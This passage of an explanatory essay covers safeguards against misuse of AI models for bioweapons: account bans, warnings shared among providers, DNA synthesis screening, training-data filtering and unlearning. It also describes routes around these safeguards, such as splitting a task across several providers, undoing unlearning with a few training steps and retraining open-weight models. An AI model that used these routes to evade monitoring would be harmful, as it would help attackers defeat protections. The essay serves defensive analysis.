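Many people can also send requests through one account. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that one of the biologists Anthropic investigated used an automatically generated account, while other requests came through a platform used by many life scientists. Anthropic would have learned little about who was asking each question by verifying only the platform.

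Verifying someone's name doesn't establish their purpose. Anthropic remained unsure what these scientists intended, but it banned the accounts associated with their research, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. A ban keeps someone out only if the company can recognise them under another name.

### Warning other providers

A wall or an identity check at one company doesn't stop someone from getting the remaining pieces elsewhere. Anthropic sometimes warns industry partners about copying campaigns, hacking, fraud and other misuse. These warnings can help partners block a known attacker, but somebody must first notice the attacker, and a task split among several companies may not look suspicious to any of them.

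Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem, because fragments that look harmless separately might form part of a dangerous organism when joined. In 2024 the White House science office published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which required federally funded researchers to buy from providers that screen their orders and customers. The office also expected providers to develop ways to detect short fragments that could form a dangerous sequence together, including those one customer ordered at different times.

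The framework thus called for each provider to act as a stateful monitor of its own customers. Such monitoring would miss a combination of fragments ordered from several providers, because no provider would have the whole set of orders. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. That July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* proposed that providers share data to help identify potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. Such sharing could stop a customer rejected by one provider from going to another, but it would be less effective against a customer whom every provider trusted.

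Language models' answers are harder to screen than DNA orders. A DNA company ships a physical product to a known customer and can compare the order with sequences from organisms known to be dangerous. An AI company gives out enormous numbers of answers on many subjects, and nobody has a list of all the sets of answers that would be harmful together.

Shared warnings can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly flagged a biologist and the others trusted its judgement, she could lose access to all their models at once. She would need to know who had flagged her and how to appeal, but giving flagged users this information might help real attackers avoid detection.

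### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can also make a model less useful to attackers by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The models were small by commercial standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

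The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject but did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training. When the researchers trained the models on relevant text to restore the missing knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as models with earlier safeguards that developers add after training.

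Unlearning without full retraining takes less compute but is much less durable. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 steps of further training could undo leading methods. This suggests the methods mostly suppressed the knowledge and left much of it in the model. Unlearning can also expose the deleted text to anyone who compares the model with an earlier version.

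A well-filtered model can still use dangerous facts given in the prompt, as the models in *Deep Ignorance* could, so an attacker who finds those facts elsewhere can supply them. Filtering therefore helps most against tasks for which the model would have provided rare, specialised information. It does little against tasks that need only common knowledge, because a developer can't remove basic chemistry or programming without making the model much less useful for everyone. It also doesn't affect harm from comparing published statistics, redacted documents or security patches.

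Developers also have to decide how much useful knowledge to give up. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge such as biology. Removing individual words and word fragments from the training data reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, and it damaged other abilities less. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

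That is strong evidence that filtering can work, but it also shows how filtering can hurt honest people who need the removed subject. A model that had lost its medical knowledge would be of little use to a doctor. A company that runs its own models can offer a filtered version to the public and an unfiltered one to verified specialists, but it then has to protect the unfiltered version from theft.

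Removal matters most for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't check users' identities, keep records of requests or ban anyone, so any protection has to be built into the model before release. Filtering the training data currently looks more promising for this than unlearning, but someone with enough relevant text and computing power can still retrain the model to restore what was removed.

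An attacker can also use a downloaded model to split a task into parts for a company's more capable model to answer, then combine the answers. Removing specialised knowledge from the downloaded model makes it worse at this only if the splitting or combining requires that knowledge.
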